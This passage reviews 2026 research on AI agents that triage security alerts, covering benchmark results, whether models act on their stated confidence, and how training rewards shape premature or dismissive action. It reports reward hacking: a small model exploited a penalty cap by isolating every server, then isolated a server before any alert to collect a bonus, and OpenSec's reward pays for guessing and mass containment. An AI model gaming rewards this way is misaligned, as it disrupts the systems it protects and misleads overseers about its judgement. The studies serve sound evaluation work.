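*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error. Its test, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded network activity into a searchable log system. The agent, which has no containment tools, receives one alert, can search the surrounding records, and must either escalate the alert to a human or dismiss it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack.

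The study appeared in October 2026, but its main results come from GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025. Tsegai and colleagues tested the model in five standard designs. The simplest made up to three searches before deciding. The others searched for longer, took a majority vote among three investigations, or reviewed their own answers. All five dismissed many attack alerts. The simplest design did best but still missed 40.4% of them, while one that wrote and answered its own checking questions missed 70.2%.

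Across the five designs, the agent retrieved no records in 211 of the 602 attacks it missed. With the ReAct design, in which each search result guides the next search, the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when it found at least one.

The same figures show that an empty search was weak evidence that an alert was harmless, although the agents treated it as a sign of that. After finding no records, they dismissed 937 harmless alerts along with the 211 attacks, so 18.4% of these dismissals were wrong. Attacks made up almost the same share of the whole sample, 18.0%. An agent that searches for the wrong address, or in the wrong hour, will find nothing whether or not there is an attack.

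These misses were less serious than they look from the percentages. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 were for the attacker's preparatory scans of websites, and many SOCs routinely ignore scans. The alerts also belonged to a single campaign, so if an agent dismissed 40% of them, an analyst might still have discovered the attack from any of the 60% it escalated.

### Demanding more evidence before dismissal

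Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that requires more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, because a wrong dismissal is harder to correct. AIDA escalates an alert only if it has concrete evidence of malicious activity. It can dismiss one if it has positive evidence of an innocent explanation, or if its investigation is complete enough to justify closing the case. It records an empty search as a gap it may still have to fill, not as an innocent explanation.

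Three language-model agents assess each alert. The Strategist chooses the searches and proposes a verdict, citing the evidence for it. The Adversary receives the evidence and the verdict but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing evidence. The Judge decides or requests another round of searches. In one case, the Strategist proposed escalating seven successful email logins within three minutes. The Adversary pointed out that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, a pattern consistent with a mail program reconnecting, and the Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

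On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of attacks and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with about 11% escalated by the simplest standard design. AIDA caught 84 more attack alerts than that design and sent analysts only about 11 more harmless ones. It made an average of 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation, while the standard designs searched about equally often before either decision.

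The debate between agents seems to matter less than the way AIDA gathers and records evidence. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6%, the same share as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Adding the Adversary and the Judge mainly reduced needless escalations, from five to one.

Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped it. But AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording that included password cracking and data theft. The agents agreed to dismiss the one it missed after a search returned only the original alert.

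A much newer model also dismissed real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) describes a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure, in which Gemini 4 reviewed alerts and either closed them or passed them to analysts. The model reduced false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier software had detected had no open alert at the end.

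Canale then restricted which alerts the model could close. Fixed rules sent the most severe alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close any other only if it reported at least 90% confidence that the alert was harmless. The restricted system also had better detection software upstream of the model. Over three simulations it detected 127 attacks, of which 102 would have reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, and all of them reached analysts too. In three further simulations, 4 of 23 such attacks did not reach analysts.

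Gemini 4 still misjudged alerts under the restrictions. In the first three simulations, it closed 109 alerts that contained traces of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. A defender can therefore tolerate some wrong dismissals if each attack has several chances to come to a human's attention.

### AI verdicts beside those of human analysts

Other agents are more suspicious than the people they assist. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent developed at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases, of which 475 involved a real attack and 319 did not. The cases recreate patterns from past incidents in cloud accounts, and the harmless ones include maintenance work and software updates that resemble attacks.

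In April 2026 the agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, although the figures for separate categories of attack imply a rejection rate nearer 69%. Begimher and colleagues estimate from operational records that experienced analysts detect 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. The agent therefore missed fewer attacks than analysts do and was about as likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack, but this comparison is rough because the analysts did not work on the same cases.

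In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues studied an AI assistant in the SOC of a large university. Analysts used it on 108 live cases from late April through July 2026. The assistant, which mostly ran on the small model GLM-4.7-Flash, could search records but not change anything. It drafted a report with a verdict, and an analyst made the final decision.

The assistant and the analyst reached the same verdict in 72 cases and opposite verdicts in seven. In all seven, the assistant called the activity malicious and the analyst called it harmless. The assistant was clearly wrong in only one of them, where the alert had linked to known malware as background information and the assistant reported the malware as though it had been on the computer.

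The other six were matters of judgement. Five depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when a detector had matched its traffic to a known attack. In four cases, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the assistant may have been right that someone was attacking, and the analyst may also have been right that there was nothing left to do.

The assistant was uncertain in 40 further cases. Analysts closed 26 of these as harmless, and 15 of those 26 involved the same alert about a service that makes a computer reachable from the internet. Students often set up such connections on a university network. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no tool for looking up the alert's base rate on that network, so better reasoning alone would not have helped.

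The study is better at showing where the assistant was too suspicious than where it was not suspicious enough. Analysts chose which cases to give it and read its draft before deciding, and no independent reviewer established which attacks were real. If the assistant and the analyst both missed an attack, the case would count as an agreement.

### Why the results differ

To compare the two kinds of error on one scale, suppose that four agents each reviewed the payments server alert, which implies a 15.4% chance of compromise, and that each agent made mistakes as often as it did in its own test. Those tests used different cases, so the table is an illustration, not a ranking.

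| Agent | Attacks flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Chance of compromise if it flags the server | Chance of compromise if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest design in ALERT-BENCH | 59.6% | 0.1% | 99% | 6.8% |
| AIDA | 96.9% | 1.2% | 94% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 4 without restrictions | 64% | 10% | 53% | 6.7% |
| Agent in SIR-Bench | 97.1% | 26.6% | 40% | 0.7% |

When the simplest design flags an attack, there is almost certainly one. But after a dismissal by this design or by unrestricted Gemini 4, the server still has nearly a 7% chance of being compromised. The log query is worthwhile above 1.3%, so the defender should run it and keep the case open. The SIR-Bench agent's dismissals, by contrast, are reliable enough for the defender to hold without a query. When it flags an attack, the probability of compromise only reaches about 40%, the point at which isolating the server immediately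 becomes as good as querying first.

None of these studies ran one agent under another's conditions, so we can only infer why some agents act too readily and others dismiss too readily. The tools each agent was given are probably one factor. OpenSec's instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have suggested that a good defender uses them. The agents in ALERT-BENCH could not contain anything. The university's assistant could call a case uncertain, and did so in more than a third of cases.

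The agent's default when it finds nothing useful probably also matters. The standard ALERT-BENCH designs usually dismissed an alert after an empty search, whereas AIDA had to keep looking or find an innocent explanation. An agent's review of its own work can also push it towards either escalation or dismissal. Using the same model and alerts, Tsegai and colleagues found that a design that criticised and revised its first answer changed 73 dismissals into escalations, while one that asked itself checking questions changed 79 escalations into dismissals. Both designs made more mistakes after the review than before.

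The proportion of real attacks in a test affects which errors it can reveal. Real attacks were present in all of OpenSec's episodes, 60% of SIR-Bench's cases and 18% of ALERT-BENCH's alerts. If only 1% of SIR-Bench's cases had been real, the same agent with the same error rates would have been right in fewer than 4% of the cases it flagged, instead of 84%. A company that relied on the published proportions could seriously underestimate how many false alarms its analysts would receive.

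Models also differ under identical conditions, so AI defenders can't be described in general as too aggressive or too passive. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with other language models on the same 300 alerts, Google's Gemma4 31B caught all 54 attacks but escalated 31 harmless alerts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B escalated five harmless alerts but missed 21 attacks.

Even a single product may respond differently from one week to the next. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, June 2026) describes trials in which an automated attacker repeatedly broke into a laboratory network protected by Microsoft Defender, with automatic response set to full automation, the default. Alerts left over from earlier trials raised the machines' risk scores, and Defender began isolating machines and restricting accounts before the attacker could get far. Prinos and Brush had to clear the old alerts between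 trials to make the results comparable. Old alerts, including false ones, may also accumulate on a working network, and a defender that counts them towards a machine's risk score could isolate a healthy server on evidence it would have ignored a month earlier.

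## Whether models act on the probabilities they report

When GPT-5.2 blocked a harmless domain in OpenSec, it may have rated the domain as probably malicious, or it may have rated it as probably harmless and blocked it anyway. OpenSec records only the action, so it can't separate these explanations, although its leaderboard calls what it measures calibration. People use that word for three different abilities:

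- discrimination, which means giving real threats higher probabilities than harmless events;
- calibration in the strict sense, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given 70% are real;
- coherent choice, which means taking the action that the stated probability and the costs imply.

A model can report calibrated probabilities that help separate real attacks from false alarms and still fail to act on them well. Suppose a model reviews 100 alerts about payments servers. It gives 80 of them a 5% chance of being real and the other 20 a 40% chance. Four of the 80 and eight of the 20 turn out to be real, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and the 20 alerts it rated higher include two thirds of the attacks. But it isolates a server only if an attack is more likely than not, so it isolates none, and the 12 missed attacks cost $2.16 million. The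 relative costs of missed attacks and needless isolations imply a threshold of 10%. With that threshold, the model would have isolated the 20 servers it rated at 40%, and the four missed attacks and 12 needless isolations would have cost $960,000.

A model that gave all 100 alerts a 12% chance would be calibrated too, but its probabilities would be no help in choosing which servers to isolate.

### Answering when mistakes are expensive

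*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models became more careful as the penalty for mistakes increased. A model earned one point for a correct answer, lost a stated number of points, from 0.1 to 100, for a wrong one, and scored zero if it abstained. It also had to state its confidence.

By the same reasoning as for the action threshold, a model facing a penalty of λ should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. Wang and colleagues checked whether each decision matched the one implied by the model's stated confidence, so a model could score perfectly on consistency even if its confidence was badly wrong.

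The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, their decisions were consistent with their reported confidence on only 12% to 62% of questions when the penalty was 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's reported confidence averaged 67%, far below the 91% needed to justify answering, and its decisions were consistent with that confidence on 26% of questions. Wang and colleagues then told the models to use this confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, but the instruction made almost no difference.

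These models date from 2025, and the prompt may have contributed to the result. Along with the scoring rule, it included an instruction to provide the best answer, which could discourage a model from abstaining when it should.

### Acting or holding with stated costs

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses a set-up closer to a defender's. A model reads about a case, such as a student who has failed every course, and chooses whether to act or hold. The prompt gives the penalty for each error. In the student's case, the penalty is 100 for supporting a student who would have stayed anyway and 1,000 for failing to support one who drops out. The model should therefore intervene if it puts the chance of dropping out above 9.1%, a threshold that isn't in the prompt. The study tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families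 on 200 cases from 20 fields, with five pairs of penalties and eight ways of wording the choice, for example as an insurance purchase or a bet.

Yamin and colleagues first asked each model five times how likely the event was, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. In a fresh conversation, the model then saw the same evidence with the costs and gave both a probability and a decision. This separates two errors. Suppose a model estimates a 15% chance that the payments server is compromised when the prompt doesn't mention costs. If its estimate drops to 5% once the prompt includes the cost of an outage, and it therefore holds, the estimate has changed although the evidence hasn't. If the estimate stays at 15% and the model holds, it has misapplied the costs. A test that scored only the final action couldn't distinguish these errors.

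When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply, and the larger models did barely better than the smaller ones. Mentioning costs also moved their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning is an easy change that reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions for three of the models, but the rate for the others was still at least 15%.

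Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired the model's own earlier probability with the action that probability implied. The examples never included the true outcome, so the training could make a model more coherent but not a better forecaster. Models trained to give short answers contradicted themselves less often, and nearly all of this improvement carried over to unfamiliar fields. The shifts in belief fell to between 2 and 12 points. But 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability when the kind of payoff was unfamiliar.

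Training on worked calculations gave the best results. After it, the three stronger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of decisions with familiar wordings. But three of the six models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of payoff than they had before training, when they were simply told to reason. The models had probably learned both the general procedure and how to handle particular wordings.

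Two of the 20 fields, detecting phishing websites and detecting spam emails, come close to threat response. The rest include loan defaults, machine failures and wildfires. Even the phishing cases are rows from a public data table turned into prose. The model chooses between two actions, cannot investigate and faces no attacker who adapts. The training also included both phishing and spam, so the study doesn't show whether coherence learned in other fields carries over to security.

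### When nobody states the costs

If a playbook calls for isolating compromised servers but omits the cost of an outage, a defender can't use it to set a threshold for acting. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models notice such omissions. In half the cases, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as a note that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The correct response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and choose no action.

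When untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. But the models trained to look for missing costs were worse at using the costs when all were given, and their decisions contradicted their own probabilities in 12% to 27% of these cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore divided the work between two trained models. One checks whether any costs are missing and passes complete cases to the other, which only decides. For five of the six models, this arrangement handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly and did better than any single model.

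For UtilityBench, Lei and colleagues estimated how serious each mistake would be but did not give these estimates to the 20 models tested, so the models had to judge the stakes themselves. The test has 15,000 questions, and a model should decline to answer half of them, for example because a necessary fact is missing. An overall score from 0 to 1 rewards correct answers and justified refusals, and deducts more for worse mistakes.

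Models that were right more often did not reliably get a higher score on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, but Gemini had the highest score of any model, 0.82, against 0.73 for Sol. When asked to choose a treatment for a woman with trembling hands but given no diagnosis, Sol named a drug and Gemini declined to answer. Lei and colleagues interpret the results as showing that neither model's readiness to answer changed much with how serious a mistake would be. Sol's readiness helped its score in fields where mistakes mattered little and hurt it in fields where they mattered a lot.

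Telling models to consider the consequences raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 0.14 but Qwen3.7 Plus's by less than 0.01. A plain reminder that it could decline raised Qwen's score by about 0.1. When models reasoned for longer, they answered more questions correctly but also answered more that they should have declined. The estimates of the stakes matched human rankings imperfectly (a correlation of 0.71), so a model may sometimes lose points for reasonably disagreeing with them.

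### Evidence that confidence does drive abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. Kumaran and colleagues first had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and measured confidence from the probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with abstention allowed. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, abstained on 57% of them, and its confidence in the first round predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did.

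One experiment tested whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention by altering the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it answered questions. The model abstained on 7% of questions when this activity was pushed towards the pattern typical of confident answers, and on 66.5% when it was pushed the other way.

Researchers told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much more cautious than instructed. When told that 46% confidence was enough, it still abstained about half the time when it was 80% confident in an answer.

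A model uses its confidence if it abstains more often when its confidence is lower. To apply the costs, it must also move its cut-off for abstaining to the right place when the costs change. GPT-4o clearly used its confidence but put the cut-off in the wrong place, even though the prompt stated the threshold. The models Wang and colleagues tested had the harder task of working out the threshold from a penalty. A model can therefore base abstention on its confidence and still respond badly to costs.

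The wording of the prompt also strongly affects how often models abstain. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Gemma rarely abstained under the instructions that had worked for GPT-4o, so they tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the strictest threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured this effect in 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention but lowered it by less than one percentage point.

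A model that often abstains can therefore appear to follow a threshold that has no effect on its decisions. If a company reworded its instructions until its defender stopped isolating healthy servers, the defender might then refrain from acting regardless of the consequences.

When costs are explicit, stronger models act more consistently with the probabilities they report than weaker models do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) presented the same choice as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the implied threshold in all three versions, while weaker models often demanded a higher probability before they would bet. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had already found that models' decisions to accept or reject contracts were roughly rational, given their own estimates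 of success. The failure that Wang and colleagues found may be fading in the best models. However, UtilityBench's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to the same generation as Terra, suggest that judging unstated costs remains difficult.

### Should the model or a separate rule choose the action?

A model can report a probability and leave the decision to ordinary software, which compares that number with the threshold. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) recommends separating the two steps so that engineers can trace a failure to its source. Some products already support this separation. *System1-Arena* (2026) compares models that return a probability for each question without writing any text, and mentions an OpenAI service that does the same with GPT-6 Luna.

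When Wang and colleagues replaced the models' decisions with such a rule, scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose for all ten models. At high penalties, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, on a scale where a wrong answer loses about one point. A fixed rule is also consistent if the probability stays the same, whereas one version of a model in Moon's study made inconsistent decisions on 40% of questions, for example by declining at a lenient threshold and answering at a stricter one. When the cost of an outage changes, the company only has to change a number in the rule, whereas a new prompt would need testing again.

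The argument for letting a model choose its action, rather than applying a rule to its reported probability, is that the model may have learned something from the evidence that the probability doesn't reflect. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) sets out a test for this. If models' actions help predict the truth even after accounting for their reported probabilities, the models must "know more than they say". Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, one reported probability predicted a model's other answers more than 90% as well as all its remaining answers together did. The best models' reports therefore seem to leave out little, though weaker models' reports left out more.

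A rule also contains only the costs and options someone wrote into it. Suppose that during the busiest sale of the year, isolating the payments server costs $100,000 instead of $20,000, which raises the threshold from 10% to 50%. A model that reads the company's calendar might detect the change, but the rule would still use 10%. Training can also outperform a rule if the costs never change. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for a single penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high.

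*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives the model explicit probability estimates but leaves the choice to it. Its agents had responded only weakly to costs, but they adapted much better once they had the estimates. This improvement may depend on the model, since Moon's small models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct.

### When the reported probability is wrong

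When a separate rule chooses the action from the probability a model reports, a wrong probability can lead to a wrong action. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves that the error adds no expected loss unless a decision threshold lies between the reported probability and the true one. For the payments server, querying the logs is the best choice between 1.3% and 40%. If the true probability is 15.4%, a model that reports 3% or 35% does no harm, because the defender still queries the logs. A report of 1% leads the defender to hold, which raises the expected cost by about $22,000, and a report of 60% leads it to isolate the server immediately, which raises the expected cost by about $11,000.

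Systematic errors are more serious because the rule repeats them. If the model reported 60% for all 585 flagged servers in a fleet of 10,000, the unnecessary haste would cost about $6.5 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of about 85% and was usually wrong. At high penalties, the rule raised its score from −0.78 to −0.46, but it would have scored zero by never answering. None of the ten models scored above zero at those penalties, even with the rule. Underconfidence also does harm. GPT-5-nano was nearly always right on school mathematics but stated an average confidence of 81%, so the rule made it abstain too often and slightly lowered its score.

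The company can at least check the model's reported probabilities against what happened. If about 15% of the alerts that the model rates at 60% turn out to be real, the software can convert 60% to 15% before applying the threshold. This correction, called recalibration, is possible only if the model reports a probability as well as its chosen action.

Recalibration needs relevant data, though. Moon applied an external threshold to recalibrated probabilities, and at a threshold of 50% this clearly outscored the prompt with the "I abstain" line, but the recalibration used answers from the same collection of questions. When Moon recalibrated on one collection and tested on another, the rule answered too readily at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than never answering. With the two collections swapped, it was merely cautious. A correction learned on one company's network and used on another,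 or learned before attackers changed their methods, could likewise make a defender act too soon.

Recalibration also needs enough labelled data. For one of Moon's models, at a threshold of 75%, the rule was worse than constant abstention after recalibration on 100 labelled questions and slightly better than it after recalibration on 200. The Illinois supercomputing centre had only 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, so a single organisation may have too few real intrusions to correct the high probabilities on which isolation decisions depend. It would have to pool cases with other organisations or stage its own attacks, and neither would exactly match its future intrusions.

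For a server with known costs and a few possible actions, the separate rule still seems the better choice because the company can inspect and correct the rule's errors. Besides supplying the probability, the model can report that a cost is missing or no longer fits the case, as the checking model does in Yamin and colleagues' pair. During the sale, it could flag the $20,000 figure as out of date before the rule isolated the server using a threshold meant for an ordinary day.

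## How training rewards lead to premature action

If a model chooses its own actions, the company may have no rule to inspect, because the model learned its threshold for acting in training. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Whoever writes the reward decides how much each kind of mistake lowers the score, and this sets a threshold for acting, often without anyone calculating it.

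### Calculating the threshold from the reward

Barnes designed OpenSec to train defenders as well as test them. Its reward adds one point for each correct containment and deducts half a point for each wrong one. An agent that leaves a real threat alone forgoes a point, which affects its choice just as a one-point penalty would, although Barnes writes that the reward does not penalise missed containment. The agent's threshold for acting is therefore a threat probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third.

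One third is well above the payments server's 10%, so this part of the reward is fairly cautious. However, the reward also caps the total penalty for wrong containments in each category of action. Once an agent reaches the cap, further mistakes in that category add no penalty, so containing another target increases the expected reward if the agent's belief that the target is compromised is at all above zero. Barnes wanted large penalties for mistakes so that agents would not contain every target, but because of the cap, agents can gain reward by doing so after the first few mistakes.

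*Teaching a 1.5B LLM to be a SOC Analyst* (2026), an account of a pseudonymous hobby project, describes a small model trained with a reward that capped the penalty for disruption at each step. The model learned to exploit the cap by isolating every server in the simulated company before the attacker had moved. The developer noticed only because every attempt had the same score. After the developer removed the cap, the model instead isolated the first server on its list before any alert had arrived, which stopped the attack at its first stage and earned a bonus.

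OpenSec's reward also deducts 0.1 points for every step, which discourages investigation. To see how much, suppose that the agent can spend a step on a log query that is right 90% of the time, as for the payments server. The best choice then depends on its belief as follows:

| Reward | Leave the target alone | Query first | Contain at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge per step | Below 5% | 5% to 82% | Above 82% |
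| Charge of 0.1 per step | Below 18% | 18% to 70% | Above 70% |
| Charge of 0.1 per step, penalty cap reached | Below 10% | Never | Above 10% |

The cap is a more serious flaw than the charge. The charge narrows the range of uncertainty in which a query is worthwhile, but a moderately unsure agent should still investigate. Once penalties reach the cap, a query is never worthwhile, because it uses a step and can no longer prevent a penalty.

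The reward also covers the agent's final report. Each correct detail about the attack earns a point, and each "unknown" loses half a point. Barnes lists no penalty for a wrong detail, so even a guess that is almost certainly wrong scores better than "unknown". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a related argument that most tests of language models mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. OpenSec's reward encourages guessing even more strongly than those tests, which score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

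The models in OpenSec's first comparison had not trained on this reward, but their scores show which behaviour earns it. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 3.46 points, although it contained something harmless in 97% of episodes. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest false-positive rate, 72%, but also the lowest score, 2.76. Barnes accepts that an agent can earn a high reward by using every containment action and warns against judging agents for deployment by reward alone, but training uses only the reward.

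### OpenSec's training run

Barnes used the reward to train a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model. After training, the model contained something in 75% of episodes and made at least one wrong containment in 70%, so it made a mistake in 14 out of 15 episodes in which it contained anything. It contained 47.5% of the real targets and submitted a report in only a quarter of episodes.

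These figures can't show what training changed, because Barnes compares them with those of Sonnet 4.5, a different and much more capable model. The conclusion reversed between versions of the paper, although the trained model's figures stayed the same. In the February 2026 version, Sonnet 4.5 had a containment rate of 85%, and Barnes concluded that the trained model had learned to act less often. In a later version, Sonnet 4.5's rate was 62.5%, and Barnes concluded that the trained model acts more often.

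The right comparison is with the same model before training. *OpenSec GDPO 4B* (2026), a page from the model-hosting company Featherless, makes this comparison, though apparently for a different run. The model took a containment action in 97.5% of episodes before training and in all of them afterwards. Its average reward rose from 2.72 to 3.24, and its false-positive rate also rose, but wrong containments per correct one fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.48.

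In that run, training raised the score without clearly improving the model's judgement. The model was already over-triggering at the start, so training can't have caused it. If the run in the paper also began at 97.5% containment, training reduced containment to 75%, which is the opposite of the later version's conclusion. This is only a possibility, because the two tests may have differed in other ways. OpenSec therefore gives good reason to expect its reward to encourage premature action, but little evidence that training on that reward had this effect.

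### Penalties for disruptive actions

An obvious way to discourage needless intervention is to deduct points for it. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested rewards with and without such deductions in two simulators. Yawning Titan represents a network as a chain of between 2 and 50 machines, along which an attacker spreads from a fixed entry point. MiniCAGE has 13 machines in three zones, and the attacker has to pass through employees' machines and then internal ones to reach a key server. They compared five rewards, given at every step:

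- one point if the attacker controls no machine (the clean-network reward);
- minus one point if the attacker controls every machine or, in MiniCAGE, damages the key server (the disaster penalty);
- the clean-network reward and the disaster penalty together;
- minus one point for each compromised machine, which they used only in Yawning Titan;
- a detailed reward with separate penalties for compromised machines and for disruptive actions, which in MiniCAGE is the simulator's standard reward.

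Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders for each combination of reward and setting, and tested each defender in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. To compare defenders trained on different rewards, they counted the machines the attacker controlled at the worst moment of each step. In Yawning Titan, with decoys available, defenders trained on the clean-network reward averaged 2.7 compromised machines, or 2.0 when the disaster penalty was added. Defenders trained on either of the two rewards that counted each compromised machine averaged over six, and those trained on the disaster penalty alone averaged more than ten.

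The MiniCAGE results show more about disruption. Its most disruptive action, "restore", returns a whole machine to a clean state, while "remove" is a milder clean-up. The table gives averages per episode, except for the last column, which is per step.

| Reward in MiniCAGE | Restores | Removals | Damage to key server | Compromised machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-network reward | 66.3 | 15.4 | 0.28 | 1.29 |
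| Disaster penalty | 28.6 | 14.3 | 4.93 | 2.77 |
| Both together | 75.2 | 10.6 | 2.56 | 1.35 |
| Standard reward | 85.6 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 1.41 |

The standard reward deducts a point for each restore, yet defenders trained on it restored machines more often than any other defenders. Bates and colleagues suspect that the relative size of the penalties is the cause. The reward deducts 0.1 points for each step that an employee's machine is compromised, and a full point for most internal machines. If an intrusion would otherwise last 20 steps, restoring an employee's machine improves the expected score only when the chance of compromise is above 50%, while the threshold for one of those internal machines is 5%. If the intrusion would last fewer than ten steps, restoring an employee's machine never improves the expected score.

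This calculation leaves out what happens when the attacker moves on to other machines. A defender that learns to tolerate intruders on employees' machines gives them time to do so. Defenders trained on the standard reward restored internal machines 57 times per episode, compared with three times for those trained on the clean-network reward. The penalty for acting may have made the defenders wait too long at first and then intervene repeatedly where intervention was more disruptive.

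Defenders trained with the clean-network reward still showed little general restraint. They intervened in about 89 of every 100 steps, counting restores, removals and decoys, compared with 95 under the standard reward. They also let the attacker damage the key server about nine times as often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. In the worst 5% of tests, the attacker held an average of 3.1 machines against them and 2.0 against the standard defenders. A company whose survival depended on one server might reasonably prefer the standard reward.

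Adding a penalty for damage to that server increased the damage from 0.28 to 2.56 incidents per episode, so penalising an outcome doesn't guarantee that training will reduce it. Training with the disaster penalty alone produced the fewest restores and by far the most damage, so a low number of disruptive actions is not evidence of good judgement.

In Yawning Titan, defenders trained on the clean-network reward restored a machine at every one of the 100 steps when the attacker moved first in each step. The attacker skips a tenth of its turns, so about ten of those restores were on machines with nothing wrong. Restoring carried no penalty and a clean network at the end of the step earned a point, so the defenders had no reason to stop. Defenders trained on the detailed reward, which subtracted half a point per restore, restored 81 times. When the defender moved first and could place decoys,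 the clean-network reward led to less than one restore per episode, because the decoys kept the attacker out.

*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier study that tested three rewards only in Yawning Titan, shows when the clean-network reward fails. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the network is clean at the end of a step only when the attacker skips a turn, so the defender rarely earns a point whatever it does and has little to learn from. On the 50-machine network, the attacker held an average of 12.7 machines under this reward, compared with 8.3 when the defender lost a point for each compromised machine.

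Neither study tests how defenders handle false alarms. An attacker is present in every episode, and in Yawning Titan the defender can see which machines are compromised at the end of each step. Bates and colleagues also did not compare the simple rewards with one based on measured costs. The numbers in the detailed rewards were largely arbitrary, so the results are evidence against guessing those numbers, but only weak evidence against setting them carefully.

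### Rewards that favour dismissal

A reward can also make a model dismiss alerts too readily. In the November 2026 triage study, Canale trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,208 simulated alerts, first by supervised training, in which the model copies correct answers, and then by reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward depended on the verdict:

| Verdict | Harmless alert | Attack |
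|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | +1 | −1 |
| Send it to review | 0 | +0.5 |
| Call it malicious | −0.5 | +1 |

With these values, the best choice is to close an alert when the chance of an attack is below 40%, call it malicious above 50%, and send it to a human for review only in the narrow range between. The best choice for the payments-server alert, which has a 15.4% chance of being real, is therefore to close it, although under the values that apply to that server, even a 2% chance justifies another log query.

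Canale withheld ten types of attack from training and then tested the model on 83 alerts from those types. After one round of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of them. Six separate reinforcement learning runs, each starting from that model, raised the share to between 43% and 86%. Wrongful closures of familiar attack types also rose, from 11% to between 14% and 34%, but correct closures of false positives rose too, from 89% to between 94% and 99%. A second round of supervised training reduced wrongful closures to 13% for unfamiliar attacks and 2% for familiar ones, and the model still closed 89% of false positives.

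Reinforcement learning did not always make the model more dismissive. When training covered every type of attack, the supervised model wrongly closed 27% of attack alerts, and reinforcement learning lowered this to 16% in the single run that Canale tried. One interpretation is that the reward pushes the model towards a particular rate of closing alerts, whether it starts above or below that rate. Because the model reported 90% confidence in every answer, nobody can check directly whether it learned to close alerts below 40%. The runs also involved little learning, since at most 39 of the 320 groups of practice answers in a run gave the model anything to learn from.

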